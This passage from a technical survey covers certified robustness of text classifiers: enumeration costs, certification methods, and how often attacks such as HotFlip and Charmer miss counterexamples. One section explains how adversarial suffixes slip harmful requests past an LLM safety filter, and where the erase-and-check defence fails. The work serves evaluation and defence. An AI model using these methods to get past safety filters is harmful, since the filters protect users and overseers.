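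| Members of the set | Small encoder, 5,000 per second | Large encoder, 1,450 per second | Language model, 1 per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85,686 | 17 seconds | 1 minute | 1 day |
| 1,436,026 | 5 minutes | 17 minutes | 17 days |
| 62.5 million | 3.5 hours | 12 hours | 2 years |
| 3.7 billion | 8.5 days | 29 days | 116 years |
| 10^31 | 6 × 10^19 years | 2 × 10^20 years | 3 × 10^23 years |

The news text that was infeasible at radius three in 2019 would now take about half a day, even with a far larger classifier. A test set of 1,000 texts, each with 200 replaceable letters, would take the large encoder almost 11 days at radius three, because each text has 1.33 million versions. The runs are independent, so 100 GPUs could finish in under three hours. Radius four has about 50 times as many versions, so finishing in the same time would take 5,000 GPUs.

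In a day, one GPU can run a language model on every keyboard-typo variant within radius two of a text, if the text has no more than about 415 letters. Adding hardware does not make enumeration feasible for the median IMDB review. Even a thousand GPUs, each doing 1,450 runs per second, would check only about 5 × 10^13 versions in a year.

### Scores that add up over positions

Some classifiers allow a program to find the lowest margin without running every text. Suppose the margin is a sum,

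m(z) = b + s_1(z_1) + s_2(z_2) + ⋯ + s_n(z_n),

where b is a constant and s_i depends only on the word at position i. The lowest margin is then b plus the lowest value at each position. For a text of 200 words with 10 synonyms each, the program looks up 2,200 values, including those of the original words. Enumeration would need 11^200 runs, or about 10^208.

A limit on the number of swaps is easy to add. For each position, the program computes the largest drop in the margin that a swap there can cause. To allow up to r swaps (radius r), it subtracts the r largest drops from the original margin. If the margin is 0.6 and the drops are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, the lowest margin is 0.2 at radius one and −0.1 at radius two. With more than two classes, the program repeats the calculation for each rival class and takes the lowest margin.

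The condition is strict because it requires that the effect of a swap not depend on any other word. A classifier that adds up a weight for each word meets it. Even the simplest film-review model of Jia and colleagues fails it, because the model averages the word vectors and passes the average through a small network, so the effect of a swap depends on the rest of the text.

A program can also find the exact lowest margin without running every perturbed text if each class score is a sum over short windows of text. The networks of Abad Rocamora and colleagues read 5 or 10 consecutive characters at a time, and each class score is a weighted sum of the results, so dynamic programming could find their lowest margin under keyboard typos. With five-character windows, the program would move through the text from left to right and store the lowest sum so far for each possible version of the last four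 characters and each number of edits. Each character has at most two versions, so each window has at most 2^5 = 32, and a text of 250 characters requires about 8,000 window values. Abad Rocamora and colleagues instead ran every text in full. Their edit rule allows insertions, deletions and the whole alphabet, so the program would have to store far more combinations. The method also fails if another nonlinear layer follows the sum.

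### Mapping typos to one encoding

If a classifier sees only a simplified version of the text, one run gives its prediction for every text with the same simplified version. *Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) bases a defence on this. Its perturbation set allows a typo in every word at once, so the set grows exponentially with the length of the text. An encoder replaces each word, misspelt or not, with a code that stands for a cluster of words, and the classifier reads only the codes.

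To compute robustness exactly, a program lists the codes that each word's typos can map to and runs the classifier on every combination. If three words in a 20-word text have two possible codes each and the rest have one, there are 2^3 = 8 combinations. The program must also look up the code of every typo, but the number of lookups is the sum of the words' typo counts rather than the product.

The encoding loses detail. A typo can turn both "at" and "aunt" into "aut". If the two words have different codes, "aut" can match only one of them, so the other word has at least two possible codes. Jones and colleagues assign such a typo to the more frequent word. Their strictest encoder avoids the problem by giving the same code to all words that share a typo, directly or through a chain of other words. A text whose words are all in the encoder's vocabulary then needs only one run of the classifier,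 but the classifier can't tell "at" from "about", although no typo turns both into the same string. Their other encoder keeps more words apart but leaves more combinations of codes to check.

With the language encoder BERT as the classifier, their best system had an average exhaustive accuracy of 71.3% on six language tasks. BERT with a typo corrector in front of it had an attack accuracy of 35.3%, and its exhaustive accuracy can be no higher. The guarantee covers only the listed typos. A synonym swap, for example, may change the code and therefore the label.

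### Discarding whole groups of texts

Branch and bound works with any classifier for which the program can compute a valid bound. The program divides the perturbation set into groups and computes a lower bound on the margins in each group. If the bound is above zero, the program discards the group. Otherwise it splits the group and tries again, if necessary until it reaches single texts, which it runs through the classifier.

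Abad Rocamora and colleagues derive a limit, G, on how much a single edit can change the margin. This limit could serve as the bound, although they don't use it in a search. If a text has a margin above 2G, every text within two edits of it has a positive margin. For the review with 205 replaceable letters at radius three, if G were 1 and the original text had a margin of 2.5, one run of the original would show that every version with one or two typos has a positive margin.

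To settle the versions with three typos, the program runs the 205 versions with a single typo. Suppose 200 of them have margins above 2. Any three-typo version that contains one of these 200 typos is two edits away from a text with a margin above 2, so it can't be a counterexample. That leaves the 5 × 4 × 3 / 6 = 10 versions whose three typos all come from the other five. In total, the program needs 216 runs instead of 1,436,026.

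The savings disappear if G is large compared with the margins. On film reviews, ordinary training gave networks with 86% to 89% accuracy and values of G between 129 and 2,850, and the bound certified none of the texts. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues forced G down to 1 during training, accuracy fell to between 63% and 67%. If the bound never discards anything, the program has to run the network on every text in the perturbation set, and computing the bounds only adds to the running time.

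The bound also becomes part of the trusted base, because if G is too small, the search could discard a group that contains a counterexample. The record must therefore list each discarded group with its bound, so that a checker can confirm that the groups cover S(x) and that every bound is valid.

### Erase-and-check

Some defences run an enumeration every time someone uses the classifier. In *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) protect a filter that labels requests to a language model as harmful or safe. Attackers can get a harmful request past such a filter by adding a suffix of meaningless tokens. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10^90 possible 20-token suffixes, far too many to try.

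Their method, erase-and-check, tries ways of undoing the attack instead. It runs the filter on the prompt as received, then without the last token, without the last two, and so on up to d tokens. If the filter flags any of these versions, the method labels the prompt harmful. If an attacker appends at most d tokens to a harmful prompt P, one of the shortened versions is P itself. So if the filter flags P on its own, the method also flags P with any such suffix. For d = 20, this takes 21 runs of the filter.

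The cost rises steeply if the attacker can put the tokens elsewhere. These are the numbers of versions for a received prompt of 30 tokens, up to 20 of which may come from the attacker:

| Position of the added tokens | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| At the end | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 411 |
| Scattered anywhere | 1.05 billion |

Kumar and colleagues used DistilBERT, a small encoder, as the filter and measured 0.30 seconds per prompt for a block of up to 20 tokens. For scattered tokens, the time rose from 0.32 seconds with up to two tokens to 4.59 seconds with four and 28.11 seconds with six.

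The certified accuracy on harmful prompts is the filter's accuracy on the same prompts without an attack. It was 92% on 520 prompts with the language model Llama 2 as the filter, and 100% on 120 prompts with DistilBERT. The method guarantees nothing for the 8% that Llama 2 misses. DistilBERT missed none of its 120 prompts, but its true miss rate could still be as high as about 2.5%, at 95% confidence.

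A filter that flagged every text would also have a certified accuracy of 100%, so the results on safe prompts matter just as much. Each additional version the filter checks is another chance of a false alarm. With up to 20 tokens erased from the end, Llama 2 passed 97% of safe prompts, but its accuracy fell faster when the method erased blocks from the middle. DistilBERT, which Kumar and colleagues had also trained on shortened versions of safe prompts, passed 98.3% with blocks of up to 30 tokens.

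The guarantee covers only attacks that add tokens. If the attacker rewords the request or changes one letter, erasing tokens cannot restore P. Erasing can also fail to restore P if the tokenizer, which splits the text into tokens, merges the last letters of P with the first letters of the suffix.

Kumar and colleagues also tested faster variants that give no guarantee. One, which checks a random 30% of the shortened versions, detected over 90% of the prompts from one attack algorithm, with suffixes of up to 20 tokens. Only one shortened version is exactly P, and a 30% sample usually misses it, so the filter must often recognise a harmful prompt with part of the suffix still attached.

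*Adversarial Suffix Filtering* (2025) proposes a later defence, also without a certificate, and criticises erase-and-check for requiring exponential computation. That criticism is fair for scattered tokens, but suffixes require only d + 1 runs.

### WordDP

In WordDP, the enumeration is part of the classifier's definition. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Attack with Differential Privacy*, start from an ordinary classifier f that gives each class a score between 0 and 1. WordDP draws random versions of the text x with up to L synonym swaps, runs f on each and averages the scores. It draws version z with a probability proportional to

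exp(ε u(z) / (2Δ)), where u(z) = exp(−‖f(z) − f(x)‖₁) and Δ = 1 − 1/e.

Versions with scores close to those of x are thus more likely, and a larger ε strengthens this effect. This is meant to achieve differential privacy, a concept from database research, which here means that a permitted change to the text can multiply or divide the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε.

WordDP certifies a text if the average score of the winning class is more than e^(2ε) times that of every other class. One factor of e^ε allows for a fall in the winning class's score, and the other allows for a rise in another class's score. With ε = 1 and two classes, the winning class must have an average score above 0.88.

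To give probabilities, the formula's values must be divided by their sum over all versions, which requires running f on every version. Even with only one synonym per word, a 200-word review has about 10^42 versions with up to 40 swaps, a limit that Wang and colleagues tested. They therefore draw n versions uniformly at random and weight the scores by the formula, which takes n + 1 runs. With a small recurrent network, certification took 6.25 seconds per IMDB review and 3.21 seconds per news text. The certificate holds only with a chosen probability, and it applies to the randomised average rather than to f.

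Their own results cast doubt on these certificates. WordDP labelled nearly all unaltered news texts correctly. Of the texts it certified, however, it labelled at most 71.9% correctly after an attack with no more than L swaps. If the certificates were valid and the attack had stayed within the perturbation set, the two figures should be close. Some of the swaps may have been outside the set, because the attack took its synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database, whereas Wang and colleagues suggest using word vectors to find synonyms for the defence.

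The proof also seems to have a gap, because it treats the list of possible versions as fixed. When WordDP receives an altered text, it draws versions within L swaps of that text, and some of these are more than L swaps from the original. WordDP has a positive probability of drawing them from the altered text but zero probability of drawing them from the original, so no factor e^ε can bound the ratio. The problem disappears only if L is large enough for every word to change.

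*CERT-ED* also certifies a randomised average, but its verifier needs to evaluate only one case for each radius, rather than enumerate such a list. The bound depends only on the numbers of deletions, insertions and replacements, and it is lowest when all r edits are replacements.

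## How many counterexamples do attacks miss?

When a perturbation set is too large to enumerate, people often test the classifier only with an attack. On smaller sets, enumeration can determine whether a counterexample exists, which makes it possible to measure how often attacks miss one. In experiments on small networks, attacks have failed to find a counterexample for anywhere from 0% to 92% of the texts that had one, depending on the search method, the edit rules and how the network was trained.

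### How attacks search

HotFlip, the attack in most of these experiments, uses the network's gradient to estimate the effect of a swap. A network represents each character or word as a list of numbers, its embedding. HotFlip runs the text through the network once, then works backwards through the layers to find how fast the loss rises as each number changes. If g is the list of these rates at one position, the estimated effect of replacing symbol a with symbol b there is

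(e_b − e_a) · g,

where e_a and e_b are the two embeddings and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. As Zhang and colleagues note, this takes a single forward and backward pass. For the review with 26 letters, that pass gives an estimate for all 26 single typos.

HotFlip's estimate is exact only if the loss changes linearly between the two embeddings. For example, if a swap raises a ReLU's input from −0.1 to 2, its output rises from 0 to 2, but its slope at −0.1 is zero, so HotFlip predicts no change.

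HotFlip uses beam search to combine several edits. It extends each of the k most promising texts by one edit, keeps the best k results and repeats until it reaches the radius. With k = 1 this is greedy search, which never revises an earlier choice.

An attacker who can't see the gradients has to rely on the scores. TextFooler, a widely used word-level attack, starts by ranking the words. Lv, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BufferSearch*, describe a general procedure with the same ranking:

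1. Delete each word in turn and record how far the score of the correct class falls.
2. Sort the words by the size of that fall and keep the top share.
3. Take the highest-ranked word, run the text with each of its synonyms, and keep the synonym that lowers the score most.
4. Move on to the next word until the label changes or no words are left.

TextFooler picks synonyms by the similarity of their embeddings, according to *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (2025). It first ranks the words by how much deleting each one changes the classifier's output, then tries synonyms in that order. A text of 200 words with 10 synonyms each needs at most about 2,200 runs of the classifier, 200 for the ranking and 2,000 for the synonyms. The ranking can mislead the search, because a word whose deletion hardly matters may have a synonym that changes the label.

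Small errors in an attack also make a classifier look more robust than it is. When deleting a word changes the label, the importance formula in *BufferSearch* includes a second term for the new class, but the term is printed with the wrong sign. With two classes whose scores add up to one, the two terms cancel, so a word whose deletion flips the label gets an importance of zero. The sign is probably a misprint, but a program that followed the printed formula would rank some of the most influential words far too low.

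*Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces Charmer, an attack that ranks the positions again after every edit. Charmer adds empty slots before, between and after the characters, so "Hello" has 11 positions, and every insertion, deletion or replacement is a change at one position. It puts a space at each position in turn to find the n positions that matter most, tries every character at those positions, and keeps the text with the lowest margin. For a text of 200 characters, an alphabet of 70 and n = 10, each edit takes about 1,100 runs of the classifier, whereas trying every character at every position would take about 28,000.

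Genetic search keeps a population of altered texts. In each round it picks pairs of texts, favouring those with low margins, combines each pair by taking every word from one parent or the other, and then makes a further random change to the result. Because some texts with higher margins survive, the search can escape dead ends that stop a greedy search, but it isn't guaranteed to.

### Edits that matter only together

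A search that adds one edit at a time can miss a pair of edits that work only in combination. Take a text with 205 letters, one permitted typo per letter, a margin of 0.5 and a radius of two. Let a be 1 if the first letter has its typo and 0 if not, and define b in the same way for the second letter. Suppose a ReLU in the network subtracts

max(0, a + b − 1)

from the margin. Either typo alone subtracts nothing, but both together subtract 1 and push the margin down to −0.5. Suppose also that each of the other 203 typos lowers the margin by between 0.01 and 0.1, and that these effects add up.

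Greedy search picks the two largest of these small effects, reaches a margin of 0.3 at best and reports no counterexample. Beam search can also miss the counterexample, because the two typos that form it rank last among the 205 single edits. It has to keep 204 of the single-typo texts to be sure of retaining one of the pair. The gradient doesn't reveal the pair either, because the ReLU's input in the original text is −1, where its slope is zero. Enumeration finds the pair among the 21,116 versions at this radius.

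### When a greedy search bounds every attack

If edits never reinforce each other in this way, a greedy search can prove robustness. Let f(A) be the largest drop in the margin that an attacker can cause by changing any of the letters in a set A. The function f is submodular if adding a letter to a set never increases f by more than adding it to a subset of that set. The example above breaks this condition, because the second letter adds nothing to f on its own but adds 1 after the first.

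Suppose f is submodular and the best r edits lower the margin by F. If a greedy search has achieved a drop of g so far, adding all r of the best edits would gain at least F − g. Their separate gains must add up to at least as much, so one of them alone gains at least (F − g)/r. The greedy search picks the edit with the largest gain, so each step closes at least 1/r of the remaining gap. After r steps, the gap is at most

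(1 − 1/r)^r × F.

Greedy search therefore achieves at least 75% of the best possible drop for two edits, 70% for three, and 63% (1 − 1/e) for any number.

For example, suppose the original margin is 0.9 and a greedy search with three edits lowers it by 0.5. No attack with three edits can lower it by more than 0.5 / 0.704 = 0.71, so every version within three edits has a margin of at least 0.19 and the text is robust. For a text of 205 letters, the search takes about 800 classifier runs, while enumeration takes 1.4 million. The search has to run the classifier on each candidate edit instead of relying on gradient estimates, because the argument fails if an estimate picks the wrong edit.

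A cruder bound uses only the single-edit versions. Under submodularity, the combined drop can't exceed the sum of the r largest single drops. The same calculation gives the exact answer for classifiers whose scores add up over positions.

*Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* proves submodularity for some common text classifiers, but only under simplifying assumptions. A trained network may well contain units like the ReLU above. Confirming by brute force that it has no such interactions would take the same runs that the greedy search was supposed to save. Without a proof for that network, the 63% figure doesn't apply, and a failed greedy search doesn't rule out a counterexample.

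### HotFlip compared with enumeration

An attack needs only one counterexample per text, so the natural measure of its failures is a share of texts. Take the texts that the classifier labels correctly before any change but that do have a counterexample. The attack's miss rate is the share of these for which it finds none:

(attack accuracy − exhaustive accuracy) / (ordinary accuracy − exhaustive accuracy).

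In 2019, Huang and colleagues published all three accuracies for shallow convolutional networks trained in four ways. Normal training uses only the original texts, and data augmentation adds randomly altered ones. Adversarial training adds texts that HotFlip has altered to raise the loss. Interval-bound training penalises the network for the worst result that a bound allows anywhere in the perturbation set. This table shows their accuracies, in per cent, and the miss rates calculated from the formula.

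| Texts and edits | Training | Ordinary | HotFlip | Exhaustive | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, up to 3 typos | Normal | 79.8 | 36.5 | 10.3 | 38% |
| | Data augmentation | 79.8 | 37.8 | 13.7 | 36% |
| | Adversarial | 79.0 | 74.9 | 25.8 | 92% |
| | Interval-bound | 74.2 | 73.1 | 73.1 | 0% |
| Film reviews, up to 3 synonyms | Normal | 84.8 | 71.3 | 69.8 | 10% |
| | Data augmentation | 85.4 | 72.7 | 71.6 | 8% |
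| | Adversarial | 85.0 | 76.8 | 74.6 | 21% |
| | Interval-bound | 81.7 | 77.2 | 76.5 | 13% |
| News, up to 2 typos | Normal | 89.5 | 75.4 | 65.1 | 42% |
| | Data augmentation | 88.4 | 77.5 | 72.0 | 34% |
| | Adversarial | 90.5 | 85.5 | 81.6 | 44% |
| | Interval-bound | 87.6 | 87.1 | 87.1 | 0% |

When attacked with HotFlip, the adversarially trained film-review network appears to withstand typos in about three out of four reviews, but enumeration shows that it does so in only about one out of four. The difference of 49.1 points corresponds to about 894 of the 1,821 test reviews. HotFlip misses far fewer counterexamples with synonyms, where the perturbation sets are much smaller, but the accuracy it measures still levels off as the radius grows, while enumeration keeps finding counterexamples.

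The four published examples of missed counterexamples are surprisingly simple, each involving a single edit: "sern" for "seen", "aloud" for "loudly", "gives" for "provides", and "tour" for "your", which flips the label of a 34-letter review from positive to negative. The attacks therefore can't have missed them because they required two edits that work only together. The gradient estimate is a more likely cause. An attack that first ran the classifier on every single-edit version would have found all four.

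A year later, Zhang and colleagues ran a similar comparison on news stories with three sets of edit rules. Each rule allows up to two replacements of a character by a neighbour on the keyboard. The first also allows up to two swaps of adjacent characters, the second up to two deletions, and the third up to two insertions. An inserted character goes to the right of an existing one and has to be one of its keyboard neighbours. These are the results for normal training and for training against HotFlip:

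| Edits besides replacements | Training | HotFlip | Exhaustive | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swaps | Normal | 71.5% | 60.1% | 42% |
| | Against HotFlip | 85.7% | 84.9% | 47% |
| Deletions | Normal | 79.0% | 62.5% | 66% |
| | Against HotFlip | 84.9% | 82.7% | 71% |
| Insertions | Normal | 79.1% | 59.0% | 71% |
| | Against HotFlip | 85.9% | 82.6% | 79% |

For the normally trained network, HotFlip makes insertions look the least harmful of the three, but enumeration shows that they are the most harmful. A plausible reason is that an insertion or deletion shifts every later character by one place, which is a large change to the network's input, and HotFlip's straight-line estimate is inaccurate for large changes.

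### Training against the attack

Training against HotFlip, the same attack used in the test, widens the gap between the two accuracies in percentage points in all eight comparisons on film reviews in the two papers, but narrows it in all four on news. The miss rate is higher after HotFlip training in all twelve comparisons, though on Huang and colleagues' news data the rates are close, at 44% and 42%.

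Part of this is a selection effect. Suppose 100 texts have counterexamples and the attack finds them for 60. If training on the attack's output repairs 50 of those 60 texts and none of the other 40, the attack now succeeds on 10 of the 50 texts that still have counterexamples. Its miss rate has risen from 40% to 80%, even though the network has improved. Training can also flatten the loss around the original text, which makes the gradient less useful for finding the counterexamples that remain. Neither paper separates these effects.

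Adversarial training made the networks more robust. On Huang and colleagues' film-review data with typos, it raised exhaustive accuracy by 15.5 points, from 10.3% to 25.8%. HotFlip accuracy rose by 38.4 points, overstating the true gain by a factor of about 2.5.

That bias can change which defence appears to be best. In the same data, adversarial training beats interval-bound training by 1.8 points under HotFlip and loses by 47.3 points under enumeration. Zhang and colleagues found several more reversals. Their own method, A3T, trains on bounds for some kinds of edit and on altered texts for the rest. It finds those altered texts either with HotFlip or by enumeration. For film reviews with up to one insertion and one replacement, the results were:

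| Training | HotFlip accuracy | Exhaustive accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 51.0% | 24.4% |
| Random altered texts | 57.0% | 33.8% |
| Against HotFlip | 70.4% | 33.4% |
| A3T with HotFlip | 66.3% | 44.7% |
| A3T with enumeration | 65.0% | 55.2% |

Training against HotFlip ranks first by HotFlip accuracy but fourth by real robustness, slightly behind training on random alterations. A defence chosen by HotFlip accuracy would therefore be 21.8 points less robust than the best one.

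The ranking of HotFlip training and A3T with enumeration also reverses for the other two edit rules on film reviews. For swaps, the paper's table lists A3T's exhaustive accuracy as 48.7%, but the improvement printed next to it and the averages in the text fit 38.7%. Both values are above the 34.8% for HotFlip training.

### Stronger attacks narrow the gap

These comparisons are from 2019 and 2020 and are better evidence about HotFlip than about attacks in general. There is good evidence that better attacks miss fewer counterexamples at radius one. In 2025, Abad Rocamora and colleagues compared Charmer with enumeration over all single-character edits in twelve groups of convolutional networks. The two methods gave identical accuracies in five groups and never differed by more than 0.17 points. Charmer's highest miss rate was about 2%.

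At radius one, though, an attack needs to find only a single edit, so Charmer can fail only by discarding the wrong positions before it tries the characters. It also saved little time on short film reviews, taking about 2 seconds per text, while enumeration took 2 to 4 seconds and gave a proof.

At radius two, enumeration ran out of time, so we can use only certified accuracy to bound how often Charmer missed a counterexample. For one group of networks on fake-news articles, certified accuracy was 75.3% and attack accuracy was 79.3%. Charmer therefore missed counterexamples for at most 4% of the articles, although the test used only 50 articles. For the most accurate news networks, the figures were 13.9% and 46.5%, so the bound is too loose to tell us much about Charmer's misses.

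All of these networks had a single convolutional layer. For transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, the evidence from attacks is less direct. Abad Rocamora and colleagues attacked a BERT news classifier with many methods. BAE-R, which replaces words, succeeded on 17% of texts, TextFooler on 79% and Charmer on 98.5%. The methods follow different edit rules, so not every failure of BAE-R means that it missed a counterexample in its own perturbation set. Still, someone who had run only BAE-R could easily have concluded that the classifier was fairly robust.

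An attack can miss counterexamples only in the texts where it fails, which is 1.5% of them at a success rate of 98.5%. Missed counterexamples are therefore a bigger concern for defended classifiers, where attacks fail on many texts.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, measured how attack success grows with the number of candidates. They tested FinBERT, a transformer that labels the sentiment of financial text, on 185 sentences. A generator supplied up to 40 paraphrases of each sentence, with a median of 35. Trying four paraphrases at random changed the label for about 11% of the sentences, trying 25 changed it for 31%, and trying all of them changed it for 39%. A search with four candidates thus missed more than two thirds of the sentences whose labels the full list could change. The full list can also miss counterexamples,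 because it contains only the paraphrases that the generator produced.

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports a similar effect for a retriever, a model that scores how well a text matches a search query. The smaller attack used 8 beams with 8 variants each for up to 128 steps, or at most 8,192 variants. The larger one used 16 beams with 16 variants each for up to 512 steps, which raised the maximum 16-fold. Adversarial training seemed to reduce the attack success rate much more when measured with the smaller attack than with the larger one.

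Much research on attacks aims instead to succeed with fewer runs. *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (2025) cuts the average number of runs per successful attack on IMDB reviews from 425 to 362, while the success rate stays at 98%. Lv and colleagues use 32.6% fewer runs on average by skipping synonyms that have had little effect on earlier texts. Fewer runs help an attacker avoid detection, but skipping synonyms leaves some versions of the text unchecked, which is a problem for a tester who wants to know whether any counterexample exists.

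### How to report a failed attack

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari argue that researchers should report a failed attack together with the search procedure that produced it. They don't accept a failed attack as evidence of robustness against their model's idealised attacker, who can move in any direction within a limit on the change in meaning.

One paper derives a statistical bound from an attack's repeated failures. If an attack fails on all of n independently chosen texts, then with 95% confidence its success rate on similar texts is at most about 3/n, or 3% for 100 texts. The bound applies only to that attack with those settings, and a different attack could still succeed on every text.

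They also identify a case in which a failed search does support a claim of robustness. If every point in a slightly smaller permitted region is close to some candidate, a failed search implies robustness at a somewhat smaller radius. The proof relies on a linear approximation of the network near the original text. The number of candidates needed grows exponentially with the number of independent directions in which the text can vary, so few practical searches come close to meeting the condition.

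Their rule is sound, but a failed attack is more useful as evidence if the attack's miss rate is known. That rate has to be measured on the same network, because training can change it. HotFlip's miss rate was 38% on one film-review network and 92% on another that differed only in its training. A tester can measure the rate by enumerating smaller sets, such as those for short texts or a lower radius, and running the attack on the same sets. A low rate there doesn't guarantee a low rate at a higher radius, where more edits can interact, but a high rate is a clear warning.

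A report of a failed attack should therefore give the edit rules, the beam width or population size, the number of runs per text and the success rate at several budgets. If the success rate is still rising at the largest budget, the search stopped too early. The edit rules matter as much as the search. Abad Rocamora and colleagues found that relaxing one rule raised the success rate against a typo-correcting defence from 0.96% to 98.09%. The report should also say whether the attack tried every version of the text with one edit. For keyboard typos in film reviews, that takes at most 206 runs per text, including one on the original.

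## What do certificates without enumeration prove, and what must be taken on trust?

When a perturbation set is too large to enumerate, a proof of robustness must cover many texts with one calculation. Interval bounds enclose every value the network could compute for any permitted text. Lipschitz and growth bounds limit how fast the margin can fall as the text changes. Randomized smoothing replaces the classifier with a vote over randomly altered copies of the text. Its certificates apply to that vote and hold only with a stated confidence.

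### Enclosing every word swap in intervals

Interval bound propagation starts from the embeddings of the permitted words. Suppose one position allows "good", "fine" and "decent", and the first coordinates of their embeddings are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The verifier stores the interval [0.2, 0.5] for that coordinate and does the same for every other coordinate and position. Together the intervals form a box that contains the embeddings of every permitted text, however many words change at once.

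The verifier then works out intervals for each layer from those of the layer before. If the inputs x to a weighted sum a · x + b lie between l and u, the sum lies within

a · (l + u)/2 + b ± |a| · (u − l)/2,

where |a| is the list of weights without their signs. A ReLU turns the interval [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. At the last layer, the verifier takes the lower limit for the correct class's score and subtracts the highest upper limit for any other class. If the result is above zero, every permitted text has a positive margin.

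Jia and colleagues added rules for multiplication and for softmax, the function that turns scores into weights that add up to one. These rules extend the method to attention layers and to LSTMs, recurrent networks that read a text word by word. The extreme values of a product are always among the four products of the factors' endpoints. The upper limit of a softmax weight is its value when its own score is as high as possible and all the others are as low as possible. Each limit is correct by itself, but together they can allow impossible combinations. If two scores both lie between 0 and 1, either weight can reach 0.73, so the limits allow both to be 0.73 at once, although real weights would add up to one.

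### A robust classifier that the bounds miss

The cost of such impossible combinations shows up even in a tiny classifier. Take a text of two words, each represented by a single number that can be 1 or 2, with the margin

m = c − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

For c = 1.5, the four possible texts have margins of 1.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, so enumeration proves robustness. The interval verifier uses only the bounds of [1, 2] on x₁ and x₂, which put each difference in [−1, 1] and each ReLU in [0, 1]. It must therefore allow for both ReLUs being 1, which gives a lower limit of c − 2 = −0.5, so it does not certify the text. For c = 2.5, the limit is 0.5 and the verifier certifies the text, although the true lowest margin is 1.5.

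No text produces the margin of −0.5. The two differences are opposites, so at most one ReLU can be positive. Interval arithmetic doesn't account for this because it stores a separate range for each value.

The box around the embeddings can cause the same problem before the first layer. If the two permitted words at a position have embeddings (0, 1) and (1, 0), the box also contains (1, 1), which is not the embedding of either word. A margin equal to 1.5 minus the sum of the coordinates is 0.5 for both words but −0.5 at (1, 1).

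Branch and bound solves the two-word example. With x₁ fixed at 1, x₁ − x₂ can't be positive, so one ReLU is always zero and the lower limit rises to 0.5. Fixing x₁ at 2 gives the same limit. Together, the two calculations complete a proof that a single calculation couldn't, but the number of groups may grow exponentially in a long text.

### A limited number of edits

A box is a poor fit for "up to three typos in 205 letters", because it also contains the text with all 205 letters changed. Huang and colleagues avoid this with a simplex whose corners are the original text and the single-edit versions, each moved δ times as far from it.

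This region contains every text with k ≤ δ edits because the change from the original is a sum of k single-edit changes, each 1/δ of the way from the original to one corner of the simplex. The edited text is therefore a weighted average of corners, with weight 1/δ on each of k corners and the remaining 1 − k/δ on the original. The argument works only if the edits are at different positions and each leaves the other positions unchanged, so it doesn't cover insertions and deletions.

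A weighted sum over the simplex reaches its minimum and maximum at corners. The verifier can therefore pass each corner through the first layer, record the lowest and highest results, and use the two passes mentioned earlier for the remaining layers.

Suppose each of the 205 typos lowers some value in the first layer by 0.01. Three typos can lower it by at most 0.03, which is exactly the limit the simplex gives, while the box gives 2.05. The box does better in the two-word example with c = 2.5 and both words free to change. There, the simplex around (1, 1) has corners at (3, 1) and (1, 3). Neither corner corresponds to a text, but including them reduces the lower limit to c − 4 = −1.5, so a verifier using the simplex can't certify what the box certifies. Since both methods give valid lower limits, a verifier can compute both and keep the higher one.

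### Training a network for its verifier

Interval bounds certify very little unless the network was trained for them. In 2019, Jia and colleagues trained convolutional networks on IMDB reviews in three ways, and measured attack accuracy with a genetic search and certified accuracy with interval bounds:

| Training | Attack accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| Data augmentation | 35.2% | 0.3% |
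| Interval-bound | 75.0% | 74.2% |

The exhaustive accuracy therefore lies between 74.2% and 75.0% for the interval-trained network, and between 0.3% and 35.2% for the augmented network. Certifying 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, while the attack took over three hours. Interval training lowered ordinary accuracy from 89% to 81%.

Two training choices raised certified accuracy. Jia and colleagues passed the word vectors through a trainable layer before drawing the box, so the network could learn vectors that fit tightly inside it. Without this layer, certified accuracy never exceeded 52.2% on their development data. They also began with narrow intervals and widened them during training, which added another 5 percentage points.

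When Huang and colleagues used word vectors that place synonyms close together, the share of texts they could certify rose by up to 33.2%. The gain was largest for a normally trained network at radius one, so better embeddings can help even without special training. Their networks had only a few layers, and they expect the bounds to loosen in deeper ones. The LSTMs of Jia and colleagues reached 63.0% certified accuracy, compared with 68.9% for a model that ignores word order.

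Anyone who has the weights and the lists of permitted words can recompute an interval certificate in milliseconds, because the calculation involves no randomness or search. They must still trust the rule for each type of layer, the code that applies it and the control of rounding errors. The permitted words can also depend on a language model. At test time, Jia and colleagues dropped any swap that made the text too improbable under such a model, so rebuilding their perturbation sets requires the same model and threshold.

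### Lipschitz certificates for edit distance

Interval bounds assume a fixed number of positions, whereas insertions and deletions change the length of the text. Abad Rocamora and colleagues instead get the certified radius from G, their limit on the effect of one edit, by dividing the margin by G and rounding down. Such a limit is a Lipschitz constant. (If the margin is an exact multiple of G, the limit still permits a tie at that radius.)

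For their convolutional networks, G is a product of three kinds of factor:

- the largest length of any character's embedding, or of the difference between two embeddings, whichever is greater;
- for each convolutional layer, the sum of the norms of its filter matrices, one for each position in the window (a norm limits how much a matrix can stretch a vector);
- the size of the difference between the final-layer weights of the two classes.

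If the embedding factor is 1, five filter matrices each have norm 0.3 and the last factor is 2, then G = 1 × 1.5 × 2 = 3. A margin of 7 gives a certified radius of 2.

The method needs only one run of the network. In the published timings it is between 900 and 140,000 times faster than enumeration, somewhat less than the "4 to 7 orders of magnitude" that the paper claims. These are the certified accuracies at radius one, for the groups of networks in which the method did best:

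| Texts | Ordinary | Exhaustive | Interval bounds | Lipschitz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 74.8% | 62.1% | 29.1% | 38.8% |
| Short film reviews | 69.7% | 45.2% | 19.0% | 18.7% |
| IMDB reviews | 74.6% | 67.4% | 61.5% | 31.4% |
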